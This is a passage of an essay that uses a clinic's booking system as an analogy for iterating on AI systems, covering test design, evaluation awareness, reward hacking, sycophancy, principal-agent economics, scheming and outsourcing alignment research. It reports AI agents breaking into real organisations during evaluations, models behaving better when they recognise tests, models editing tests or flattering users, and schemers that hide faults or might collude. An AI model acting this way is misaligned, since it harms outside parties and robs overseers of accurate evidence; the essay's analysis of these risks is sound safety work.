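One engineer can sometimes supervise far more work than these studies suggest. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, in 2021 in a programming language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an AI model to translate it into another language, Rust. The first Rust version took 11 days. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an early version of its model Fable, so he is not a neutral judge of the model's performance.

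Sumner went about it much as Maxwell had recommended. Bun had stability problems, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. He had been planning to enforce safer habits in Zig, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* recounts that he decided instead to spend a week finding out whether the model could rewrite all of Bun in Rust. He didn't expect it to work, and said during the rewrite that he might well throw all the code out. Within days most of the tests were passing, and he decided to keep it. Few people would have begun a complete rewrite that they expected to fail if it had meant paying programmers for a year.

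The resulting pull request added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, someone would have needed 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read it. Sumner could skip most of that reading because Bun already had a large set of automatic tests written in a third language, TypeScript. They check what the software does from the outside, so he could run the same tests on both the old version and the Rust one. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor, because it let the AI work through much of the port on its own, with the tests showing what still failed.

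Sumner knew the original code better than almost anyone, and he had also prepared. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that before any coding, he spent about three hours with the model working out how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and saved the conclusions as a written guide. For most of the 11 days, he watched the AI's work and read its output. When he found a problem, he changed the instructions for the whole process instead of correcting the single mistake by hand.

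This review was fast because people had already done most of it. Over five years, Bun's users had complained, its programmers had fixed problems, and the tests recorded what the software should do. Sumner wanted the new system to work almost exactly like the old one, although Brooks thought nobody who makes that request really wants exactly that. People had finished deciding what to build, which Brooks considered the hardest part, before the model started writing code.

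The clinic has nothing similar, because its paper diary can't run tests and the rule about morning slots was in the receptionists' heads. Once the clinic's first good system has been running for a few years and has a test for every reported problem, an AI might well replace all of it in a day. Fast building will help much less with that first system, because those problems will not yet have been discovered.

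### Trials that do damage

The clinic could go back to its paper diary when the first version failed, but some mistakes are permanent. If a trial version emails every patient somebody else's appointment details, the clinic can switch it off within minutes, but patients will still know what they read about each other.

The usual protection is to run the trial somewhere harmless, such as on a copy of the system filled with invented patients. AI companies do this too when they test what a model could do to other people's computers. In July 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed that during such evaluations its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations instead of practice targets, because the evaluations were not set up as intended. The evaluations themselves therefore did harm, although Anthropic ran them to find out what its models could do before anyone was harmed.

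A booking system under test normally stays inside the test environment. A capable AI agent looks for ways to complete its task, and it may go through a gap in the barrier around the test, even if nobody planned for that. The barrier therefore has to withstand abilities that the company is still trying to measure.

Faster building can make this worse. In the 66 days that six slow rounds took, the clinic could fit 58 fast ones. If each trial has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such accident is

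1 − 0.99ⁿ,

or about 6 per cent over six trials and 44 per cent over 58. Cheap retries therefore need safer trials, and a customer who spends some of the time she has saved on backups and a proper test copy will usually be better off than one who spends it all on more versions.

Wentworth and Maxwell disagreed about, among other things, whether retries remain possible at all. When Maxwell accused him of letting the perfect be the enemy of the good, Wentworth replied in the comments that this was advice for "writing emails and cleaning the house, not nuclear security". He expected powerful AI to be much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he gives a sudden jump in ability as one familiar reason trial and revision might fail, because whichever system makes the jump has to be right on the first try.

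Wentworth's worry applies to systems whose failures nobody could contain. By contrast, an AI that writes the clinic's software on a test copy, without access to the live records or the internet, can fail fifty times and waste only the reviewers' time. People disagree about how near uncontainable systems are. The ease of generating another version can't settle that disagreement, because the damage from a failed trial of such a system has little to do with how easy it is to build.

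### Trials that differ from use

A trial also has to resemble later use. If the receptionists test the booking system with twenty patients on a Tuesday in August, they learn little about how it will handle two hundred on a Monday in January. Developers therefore try to make their tests realistic, but they seldom have to worry that the software will behave well only because it is being tested.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected when the car was undergoing an emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators had tested the cars repeatedly but learned almost nothing about how much they polluted in normal driving.

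Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose. An AI model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, since the difference is often obvious. Tests tend to be tidy, to use invented names for people, and to put things like a file of secret passwords where they are easy to find, such as in the first folder. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell the two apart, using 1,000 prompts and records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

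Recognising a test does harm only if it changes how the model behaves. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), reported causal evidence that models act covertly against their instructions less often when they are aware of being tested than when they are not. The models in both studies are more than a year old. Stronger models are probably better at spotting a test, though test writers have been trying to make tests harder to spot.

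A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has a fault that would show in one in ten realistic tests. It recognises a test with probability *q* and then behaves well. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests is

(1 − 0.1(1 − *q*))ⁿ.

If the model never recognises a test, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing 50 of them. If it recognises nine out of ten, the chance is about 60 per cent. Running more tests would eventually expose the model only if it fails to recognise some of them, so if every test has the same giveaway, it can pass any number.

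The need for harmless trials conflicts with the need for convincing ones. An AI company can make a test safer by cutting the model off from the internet and giving it pretend tools and customers, but each of these changes gives the model another clue that the situation isn't real. Connecting real tools makes the test more convincing, but then a mistake may affect real people.

The clinic could get around this by letting one doctor's patients use the new system for a month while everybody else stayed with the old one. The system would be in real use, but a fault would affect at most a quarter of the patients. AI companies can likewise release a model to a few customers first and watch what it does. A gradual release takes longer, because each stage adds days of waiting that faster building can't remove. It also depends on faults appearing at small scale and doing limited damage there. A model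 that behaved badly only when it had access to something important would get through the early stages without trouble.

### Where trial and revision works

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* starts from a claim that optimists can accept. Wentworth writes that we will probably survive if people can see the problems with AI systems and revise them, so those who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where this fails. That may be good advice for choosing a research topic, but it doesn't tell us how common such cases are, and someone who reads only about failures could easily come to think they are the rule. The question in the title of an October 2025 post, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, deserves as much attention as Wentworth's.

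Optimists gained a good example in September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Like the clinic's receptionists, the company refused a finished product because it was not what it wanted, even though the model had been expensive to build and competitors were releasing their own. Anyone who argues that AI companies will accept whatever their systems produce has to explain this decision.

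The conditions in this case were also favourable, because the fault showed up in testing, before release, and was of a kind that people can see in a record of what the model did. A company that rejects one visibly flawed model has shown that it can recognise that flaw and is willing to act on it. We can't infer how many less visible flaws remained in the models it did release, just as the receptionists' complaint about the morning slots doesn't show that the patient records were secure. Much also depends on how OpenAI corrects the model, since training can remove a problem or merely stop it from showing in tests.

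The next attempt with AI will also involve a somewhat different system. When the clinic's developer fixed the slot rules, the rest of the software stayed the same, so everything the receptionists had learned about it still applied. An AI company's next model is usually more capable than the last and may do things its predecessor couldn't. In 2020, Wentworth compared this to extending a wooden truss bridge. The design works over a short distance and is certain to fail at some greater length, but nobody knows which. Each short bridge that stands is evidence about bridges of that length and a little longer.

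Maxwell complained that Wentworth was retreating, since a design that is hard to make perfectly reliable is very different from one that fails by default. He had a point, because builders have always built bridges longer than those they had tried before, and most bridges stand. They add a little length at a time and inspect the beams before adding more. An AI company can similarly make each model only slightly more capable than the last and study it properly before training the next. It would then need more rounds to reach any given level of ability, each with a full review and a full wait, which are the parts of the round that AI has shortened least.

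## What the developer stands to gain

More rounds of revision help a customer only if the developer uses them to remove faults. She could also use them to learn which faults the customer overlooks. The optimistic argument assumes that the developer has reason to satisfy the customer, but even a human developer's interests only partly match the customer's.

The clinic's developer wants the booking system to work so that she gets the final payment and a recommendation. But she would earn more by billing forty hours for a reminder feature that took twenty-five. She could save work by storing passwords carelessly, and the manager would probably never know. If she wrote code that nobody else could follow, the clinic would have to come back to her for every change and pay whatever she asked. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one party takes less care than it should because the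 other can't observe how careful it is.

Most developers presumably resist these temptations most of the time. Contracts, reputation, professional standards, and the customer's power to leave or sue restrain them to some extent.

### What fixed prices and hourly rates reward

Suppose an hour of work costs the developer $60 and she charges $100 for it. Protecting the passwords properly would take 20 hours. On an hourly contract she makes $800 in profit by doing this, and she would make just as much by spending the time on something the clinic doesn't need. On a fixed-price contract she saves $1,200 by skipping the work. So a developer is tempted to do too much when she is paid by the hour and too little when she is paid a fixed price. For the passwords, the clinic would be safer with an hourly contract, since the most likely harm is a larger bill.

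Fixed prices protect the customer's budget, but they can also discourage iteration, which is how customers find out what they want. When the receptionists ask for their morning slots back, a developer on an hourly contract is paid for the few extra days of work. A developer on a fixed price does that work unpaid, unless she can point out that the ten pages never mentioned the slots and charge extra. *Outsourcing Agile Projects with Time-and-Material Contracts* gives the dominance of fixed-price contracts as one reason client organisations have been reluctant to use agile methods with outside developers.

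Large customers mix the two forms. *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) examines 270 contracts that a large international bank signed between January 2000 and April 2003, and records how much business each developer had already done with the bank.

| Type of contract | Number | Average value of the developer's earlier contracts with the bank |
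|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no changes allowed | 42 | $0.4 million |
| Fixed price, with a procedure for changes | 139 | $4.6 million |
| Part fixed price, part hourly | 32 | $5.8 million |
| Hourly, up to a maximum | 14 | $3.7 million |
| Hourly, with no maximum | 43 | $7.1 million |

The developers with the strictest contracts had about a tenth as much history with the bank as those on ordinary fixed prices. Developers whose hourly bills were capped had about half as much as those without a cap. Fink and colleagues interpret the stricter terms as insurance against developers the bank didn't know well. Their figures leave out business from before 2000, and reflect what the bank feared rather than how often developers cheated. Even with a standard contract and about 3,000 permanent IT staff, the bank mostly gave the loosest terms to developers it had used before.

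### How far a good name goes

Taking a developer to court is often a poor remedy. Nobody knows how hard a custom program will be to write until the work has started, and when it runs late, each side can blame the other. Olken (2008), summarizing research on Indian software firms in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, describes two other ways customers can protect themselves. They can agree on a fixed price, so that the developer pays for any overrun, or they can refuse to hire her again. Developers prefer hourly contracts, but a customer will agree to one only if the developer has a good reputation. If this is right, hourly contracts should be more common for older firms, which have survived by keeping customers, and for firms working with a customer for the second time.

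Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, tested this with data on 230 projects by 125 firms. They found that both the original contracts and the outcomes after renegotiation varied with characteristics that plausibly go with a good reputation, even after allowing for other differences between projects, clients and firms. An older firm may also be more competent, and customers might reward that too, but the study is good evidence that customers in this industry relied on more than the contract.

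Olken also sets out a model by the economist Jean Tirole in which reputation keeps a seller honest. Let *p* be the price of a job, *G* the cost of doing it well, and *λ* the chance after each job that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. Bad work costs the seller nothing. An honest seller expects to earn (*p* − *G*)/*λ* in total, whereas a cheat collects *p* once and never works for that customer again. Honesty pays when

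(*p* − *G*)/*λ* ≥ *p*.

If a job sells for $100,000 and good work costs $60,000, honesty pays as long as *λ* is at most 40 per cent, that is, as long as the seller can expect at least two and a half jobs.

In this model the customer always notices bad work. Suppose instead that she notices it with probability *d* after each job. A developer who always cheats then expects

*p* / (1 − (1 − *λ*)(1 − *d*)).

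With the same prices and a *λ* of 10 per cent, an honest developer expects $400,000. One who cheats expects $100,000 if the customer always notices and about $526,000 if the customer notices one time in ten. Cheating earns more on average once the customer fails to notice more than about five bad jobs in six. So concern for her reputation would make the clinic's developer restore the morning slots, whose absence the receptionists are certain to notice, but gives her little reason to protect the passwords.

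Professional standards motivate some good work that reputation does not. A developer who would be ashamed of careless password storage protects the records even though no customer will thank her. Tirole's model includes such people as honest sellers, who always do good work, alongside dishonest sellers, who never do, and strategic sellers, who do whatever pays. A customer can screen out the dishonest sellers by paying nothing for a first job, because they will never be offered a second. Strategic sellers accept that loss and then behave exactly like honest ones for as long as it pays. The clinic needs an honest developer for its passwords, but the manager can't learn from a trial period whether she has found one.

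### The executive and the error messages

An AI system earns no wage and doesn't need recommendations to other clinics. Its tendencies come from training, in which a company has the model attempt many tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score plays part of the role that a contract plays for a human developer, and it has some of the same gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts between people usually fail to cover every situation, perhaps unavoidably, and suggests using the economics of such contracts to study alignment. Courts or shared customs can often fill gaps in a contract. A model learns a lot about human customs from text, but the score rewards it for following them only where that affects the result.

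In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth describes a software executive worried about errors. The executive pays developers a bonus for any change that reduces the error messages on his dashboard and docks their pay for any change that adds to them. The developers soon stop having the program report problems, so it fails silently.

Suppose the program has 100 faults, and each produces one error message a day. Repairing a fault takes a day, while deleting its message takes a minute. Over a year the developers repair 30 faults and silence another 60. The dashboard then shows 10 messages a day, down 90 per cent, but 70 faults still affect customers. The executive could once have worked through all 100 faults, but now he can see only 10. Wentworth objects mainly to this loss of information, because trial and revision can't correct a problem that nobody sees.

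The developers don't need to intend harm. One might sincerely think the messages were clutter, collect a large bonus for tidying them up, and find colleagues copying her. Wentworth says selection pressure is enough to produce this behavior, which makes the story relevant to AI systems that don't intend to deceive anyone.

Wentworth compares the bonus to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an AI company trains a model to give answers that human judges approve of. The training will fix some problems that the judges notice. It will also favour answers whose faults they systematically overlook, and Wentworth expects this even from weak models. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment method he knows of that makes problems harder to see.

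He considers the objection that real organisations create such incentives all the time and we have survived. He agrees that they do, and that large organisations are notorious for hiding problems, but thinks we have survived only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century human abilities. That may answer someone who doubts that hidden problems could be catastrophic, but it doesn't explain why firms with bad bonus schemes still sell usable software. One likely reason is that customers phone to complain whatever the dashboard shows, so the firms have another source of information. AI companies hear from users too, so training on approval does most damage where the judges and the users overlook the same things.

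### Models that learned to convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect. They trained a model with RLHF on two tasks with known answers: questions about long texts and programming problems. They hired qualified people through a freelancing site and universities to judge the model's answers from before and after this training. Each judge had limited time, for example three to ten minutes, to decide whether an answer was correct.

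The training made the model better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which judges accepted its answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the texts and 18.3 per cent for the programs. A leading method for detecting deliberately deceptive models did not work on these models, which nobody had meant to make misleading.

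These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique for a 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to hack. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. So the figures of 24.1 and 18.3 per cent illustrate, at most, what happens when a company trains a model on a badly broken score, not how misleading ordinary RLHF makes a model.

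*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* also accepts the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and says this has happened in AI products.

Other evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of telling them the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews this research. In 2024 Sharma and colleagues examined human judgements that Anthropic had collected for training and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In a 2025 study, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time, though that figure was not typical. In another, models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the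 user described. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to rely on.

The judges in Sharma's data are in much the same position as Wentworth's executive. They preferred the agreeable answer slightly more often, though nobody had told them to reward flattery, and training amplified the preference.

### When the model works on the score

Flattery is a mild form of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on the measure it is trained or tested on without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A cruder example is a coding model that edits the tests so its faulty program passes.

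Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 it gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the values robust.

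A model's success rate can depend heavily on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model honestly completes 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 62.5 per cent if the tester discards those 20 attempts. None of these figures is simply the right one, because we don't know how many of the 20 tasks the model could have done honestly. A clinic manager using test results to choose a developer would want the 20 cheating attempts reported separately.

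In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A developer does good work by asking the clinic's manager how she will judge the system. Breaking into the manager's office to read her checklist would be a crime, and fear of prosecution would stop most people who felt tempted. The agents had a hacking task, so they were bound to try some kinds of attack, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they had no career or liberty to lose.

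The incident is evidence that a capable system may put a lot of effort into learning about its score, and that this effort can harm people outside the test. It is not evidence of how models behave in ordinary work, such as writing a booking system.

### Whether we can choose a model's motives

Optimists can reply that an AI company has more control over its models' incentives than any customer has over a developer's. The company can train one model in two ways and compare the results, while the clinic can't raise the same developer twice under different bonus schemes to see which makes her more honest. If the company finds that its judges prefer flattery, it can instruct them differently or, where the facts are known, score answers against them. Wentworth's executive could likewise scrap his bonus scheme, and would if he understood what it had done.

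The company can also test copies of a model far more often than a customer could test a human programmer. If a model would store passwords carelessly in one job out of a thousand, 3,000 independent tests have a 95 per cent chance of revealing this at least once. But this many tests will usually miss much rarer faults. A model that does something harmful in one job out of 100,000 will pass all 3,000 tests about 97 per cent of the time, and if customers then give its copies ten million jobs, we should expect about 100 incidents. These calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

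In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra doubts that good behaviour in training reveals much about a model's motives. She compares the AI company to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints, who want what is best for the child; some are sycophants, who want the child's short-term approval; and some are schemers, who want the company for themselves. The child has no references and must decide from an interview or a trial. In a long trial, a good sycophant and a good schemer could both look like saints.

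Cotra's schemers are Tirole's strategic sellers with much larger ambitions. Her comparison of AI companies to a child choosing an applicant is unfair to the companies in some respects, since they can run the same model through thousands of trials, change its training, or start again, and a child can't do the equivalent with an applicant. But Cotra gives a reason why trials might not be enough. If a model has only seen red objects of a certain shape, it can get every answer right by learning either the colour or the shape. Most people would expect it to learn the shape, but researchers have found that models usually learn the colour, because that rule is easier to learn in training, for reasons that are not well understood. Similarly, a model that always tells the truth and a model that tells the truth only when someone can check would get the same score from a judge who can check every answer,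 and people could be wrong about which of the two is more likely to result from training.

The main disagreement about the clinic's passwords is whether rewarding honest answers where people can check them produces a model that is also honest where they can't. By Cotra's account, optimists tend to think it probably does, which would give the AI something like a developer's professional standards. Pessimists think training is more likely to produce a schemer. Good results on questions people can check won't settle this, because both sides expect them.

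Cotra's optimists would also reward models for reporting one another's bad behaviour, so that even a sycophant would have reason to expose a schemer. Pessimists reply that the schemers might cooperate once they were collectively stronger than people. Cotra thinks it's unclear whether punishing a sycophant for bad behaviour would reform it or teach it to hide what it does. An AI company could hold back one kind of check during training and use it only afterwards. If the model does as well on that check as on the others, it has probably learned more than how to please its judges.

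### Two suppliers

So far, "the developer" has meant both the AI system that writes the software and the AI company that sells the system's services. The analogy hides this difference because an independent programmer both does the work and collects the money. With AI, the system's dispositions determine how it does the work, while the company's commercial interests influence what the company trains the system to do and how much it charges.

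The company's interests are closer to a human developer's than the model's are. If the company charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes, it gains from long answers and extra attempts, like a developer paid by the hour. If it charges a flat monthly fee, it saves money when the model does less work for each customer, like a developer paid a fixed price. The model gains nothing either way. The company might also profit from making the clinic dependent on it, for example by having the model build systems that work only with the company's other products.

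A fault can come from either supplier. A model might do exactly what its company wants when the company wants something bad for the clinic. Or the company might want an honest model, train it carelessly, and sell a sycophantic one without realising it. Competition and consumer law could help with the first problem, but they would not do much for the second until somebody noticed the fault, since a company can't correct a disposition it doesn't know about.

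Optimists point out that AI companies lose customers over visible faults, and OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update is a fair example. Once the flattery became obvious, OpenAI had good commercial reasons to remove it. Those reasons would have been weaker if the flattery had been subtle enough for people to enjoy without noticing. Since a company's customers all use copies of the same model, news of a fault can spread among them in a day. This makes the company's reputation more sensitive to faults customers can see, but has little effect on how sensitive it is to hidden ones.

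### What principal–agent theory predicts

Economists have written extensively about agents who work for principals with different interests. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this work to criticise a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems gradually gain influence by gaming people's standards. Hanson wrote that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists know about agency failures. He took the scenario to imply enormous "agency rents", which are what agents get beyond the minimum needed to persuade them to do the job.

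Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano about this, and he didn't think his scenario needed unusually high rents. In their reading, AI systems might collect ordinary rents and later use them against people. The theory measures how much an agent can extract, not what the agent does with the proceeds. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, the harm isn't an agency rent.

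According to the theory, agents tend to extract larger rents when tasks are complex and when principals find it harder to monitor them, and both could become true as AI improves. Competition tends to lower rents, and it might be strong among AI systems because a company can copy a model far more easily than it can train another person. Carlier and Davidson don't think the lack of a wage matters much, since an AI might value something else, such as computing power to use for its own purposes. But a model will seek computing power only if its training has made it do so, and the theory takes an agent's wants as given.

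Carlier and Davidson found two larger gaps. First, most models in the literature assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. This excludes the actions nobody thought of, which are what people who worry about AI accidents fear. Second, after a long search that included conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less able to reason than the agent. A reader noted that they had not described how they searched, so there may be more. A small change in the assumptions about the task can also completely change the best contract in such models.

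Hanson replied in the comments that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so the theory has coped with unawareness. He thought that anyone who considered AI radically different should have to argue for that view. His demand is reasonable in the clinic's case, because the manager knows much less about software than her developer does, and the work on credence goods is about customers in that position. But those customers mostly lack information. Economists seem to have studied very little the case of a principal who couldn't follow the agent's reasoning even with all the information.

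*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory both to people who delegate to AI and to AI systems that delegate to other AI systems. It argues that economists already have terms for some of the ways a model might secretly pursue its own goals. Those terms may help researchers design better arrangements, though they do not show how likely a model is to have such goals.

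In Christiano's scenario, companies that aim at profit end up manipulating their customers, and police forces that aim at fewer complaints end up suppressing complaints. But Carlier and Davidson mention Ben Garfinkel's observation that since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more measures like these and pursued them harder, while life has got better. This is a good reason not to expect every measure to end in disaster. Throughout that period, however, people could usually see when a measure had gone wrong and could change it.

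### When the customer cannot leave or sue

Carlier and Davidson suggest that people will use AI systems only where they can enforce agreements with them, because otherwise they would soon notice and stop. One commenter found this plausible but far from certain. The argument depends on the customer's power to leave, and it is convincing for the clinic as long as the clinic can go back to its paper diary. Five years later, the receptionists who knew the old rules may have retired. The manager could then replace the AI only with another AI, which might have the same faults if its company had trained it in the same way.

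Suing has similar limits. The clinic can't sue the model, but it may be able to sue the AI company, depending on the contract and the law. The threat of a lawsuit could strongly restrain the company, since sellers in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues behaved much better when they were liable for doing too little. But the clinic would have to discover the harm and show who caused it, and the company would have to be able to pay. Compensation also depends on working courts, which might not survive a severe enough disaster.

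In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong makes a related objection to Hanson. He thinks agents betray their principals as far as they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals that can punish powerful AI systems, which he doesn't think we can count on having. This is too harsh on human agents, many of whom protect passwords even when nobody will ever check, because they have standards of their own. If an AI system had no equivalent standards and nobody could punish it, it would lack both of the things that keep human developers honest.

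A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post thought this objection took the contract too literally. In the commenter's view, people will delegate to AI systems by setting the systems' motives, and a system with the right motives keeps the agreement without outside enforcement. That would work even when the principal can't leave or sue, but only if training has produced those motives, which is difficult to verify from the system's behaviour alone.

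Outside evaluators could help with this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

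An evaluator inside the company could see things that no customer can, such as how the company scores its models, how often the models cheat during training, and what the company does when it catches them. She could warn the clinic about a fault that its staff would never have found. Reputation is weakest as a check on things that customers can't see, and her work would make the company's reputation depend partly on those things.

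Much would depend on the evaluator's terms. If the company chooses her, pays her and can end her contract, she has reasons to be lenient, and her work is hard for outsiders to judge. If she can't publish her findings or delay a release, the company can ignore what she finds. She also can't give the clinic another system to switch to or compensate its patients, but a credible report from her could help a court decide who was at fault.

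Her tests could also become unreliable, as the executive's dashboard did. If the company trains each model on her findings until she has no more complaints, it may have fixed the faults or only taught the model to avoid the ones she looks for. Keeping some of her tests secret from the company and replacing them often would help.

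## The hardest case: asking an AI to do alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and they look for ways to find out whether the systems do. Much of their work consists of experiments on existing models, but some consists of arguments about systems nobody has built yet.

An AI company that has an AI do its alignment research may rely on bad research to decide that its next model is safe, and then have that model do the next round of research. The clinic doesn't face this risk, because after getting a bad booking system, its staff can judge the next one as well as before. Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that outsourcing the research will usually fail because of the customer's ignorance, however good the AI is.

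### Seven perpendicular red lines

Wentworth begins with "The Expert", a comedy sketch about a business meeting. The client wants seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw this. The client replies, "So in principle, this is possible." She doesn't know enough geometry to see the difficulty. On a flat sheet of paper, only two lines can be perpendicular to each other, and seven would need seven dimensions.

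Wentworth thinks this is what normally happens when people outsource thinking they could not do themselves. With luck, the expert works out what the client needs, ignores the nonsense and adds some harmless decoration to please her. Otherwise he may hide the problems from her or guess wrongly at what she wanted, or both may wrongly believe they have understood each other, which is called the double illusion of transparency. A cleverer expert would not help much, because the client would still be asking for the wrong thing. Wentworth complains that the usual plans for automating alignment research, such as training a model on human ratings of its research or having copies of it work together, improve only the expert.

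In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of the plan it has just proposed. The model continues the conversation with likely text. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds, correctly, that it is only predicting text and not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. None of them has noticed that a likely continuation need not be true. Wentworth expected at least 30 per cent of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot this mistake, and he was more worried about subtler ones.

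The example supports his argument better than the sketch does. DirectedEvolution pointed out in the comments that the client and the expert could have revised drawings until she was satisfied. She can't describe what she wants but would probably recognise it, much like Boehm's users. The boss can't judge the model's answer by looking at it, because it reads the same whether it is true or false. Companies now train their models to answer questions, so this mistake is somewhat dated, but a boss can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct finding.

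### Choosing an expert and noticing failure

Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic in one respect, because it includes an honest and competent expert. He thinks a client this ignorant is at least as likely to hire someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to hide the problems. This is Graham's design paradox again, except that an AI company chooses which behaviour to prompt or train instead of which person to hire. A model that has learned from the internet can imitate a careful researcher or a confident crank. If the people rating its papers can't tell the two apart, training will not reliably favour the researcher.

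The last step in Wentworth's argument is that the client often doesn't notice she has failed. When that happens, more rounds won't help, because she doesn't know there is anything to correct. The case against the optimistic argument depends heavily on this step, because customers can recover from the other problems. The clinic's manager approved a defective plan and hired a developer who had never worked for a clinic, but the receptionists still exposed the mistake within a week.

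Wentworth says only that when outsourcing fails, the customer often doesn't notice. His uncle did notice, because he could see that his app was slow and buggy. Estimating how often alignment researchers would overlook a failure requires empirical evidence, which a comedy sketch doesn't provide.

### Better controls and better-informed clients

Wentworth considers two remedies, one of which is a better interface. He retells a story about a bomber whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots about to land kept retracting the wheels. Attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. A chat window similarly encourages people to treat a model's output as somebody's sincere answer. Wentworth suggests, without much confidence, that the screen could introduce each reply with "The mysterious pile of tensors says:". Tensors are the arrays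 of numbers inside a model.

An interface can't help much when a user first has to learn a long series of unfamiliar ideas. Wentworth's main worry, though, is that the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, and so must be an expert or work closely with one. The people who put the rubber wheel on the lever knew what to fix because pilots had made the mistake repeatedly and everyone could see it. Someone designing an interface for alignment research may have to anticipate mistakes whose damage won't show until much later.

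The other remedy is a client who understands more, and Wentworth thinks even partial understanding helps. A boss who had thought about how a model can be wrong without deceiving anyone would be somewhat more likely to question the answer in his example. The earlier calculation supports this. If the customer learned to catch 60 per cent of bad versions instead of 30 per cent, the bad share of what she accepted would fall from 15 to about 9 per cent, though she would still be far from expert.

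Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to outsource alignment to study it themselves. He says they should concentrate on aligning systems much smarter than people rather than on tricks that will probably stop working as models improve. He admits that they won't get very far, because no such systems exist to learn from.

### Whether people would do better alone

In the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes said he found the argument odd. He reasoned that people too ignorant to recognise a good solution from an AI would also fail to recognise one from a human. Their ignorance would make both plans fail, so it gives no reason to prefer the one without AI. Wentworth answered that people who want to hand over the problem are usually trying to avoid its hard parts, and so understand it less well than people who try to solve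 it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said that this did not describe him. He wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they will be better at automating it later. He also said that the sketch is a parody, and that non-experts work productively with experts all the time. In his view, if today's researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they would also be reasonably likely to succeed with the help of many AI systems of roughly human ability. He allowed that later research might require skills that today's researchers lack, and that some work may not go faster when more workers share it.

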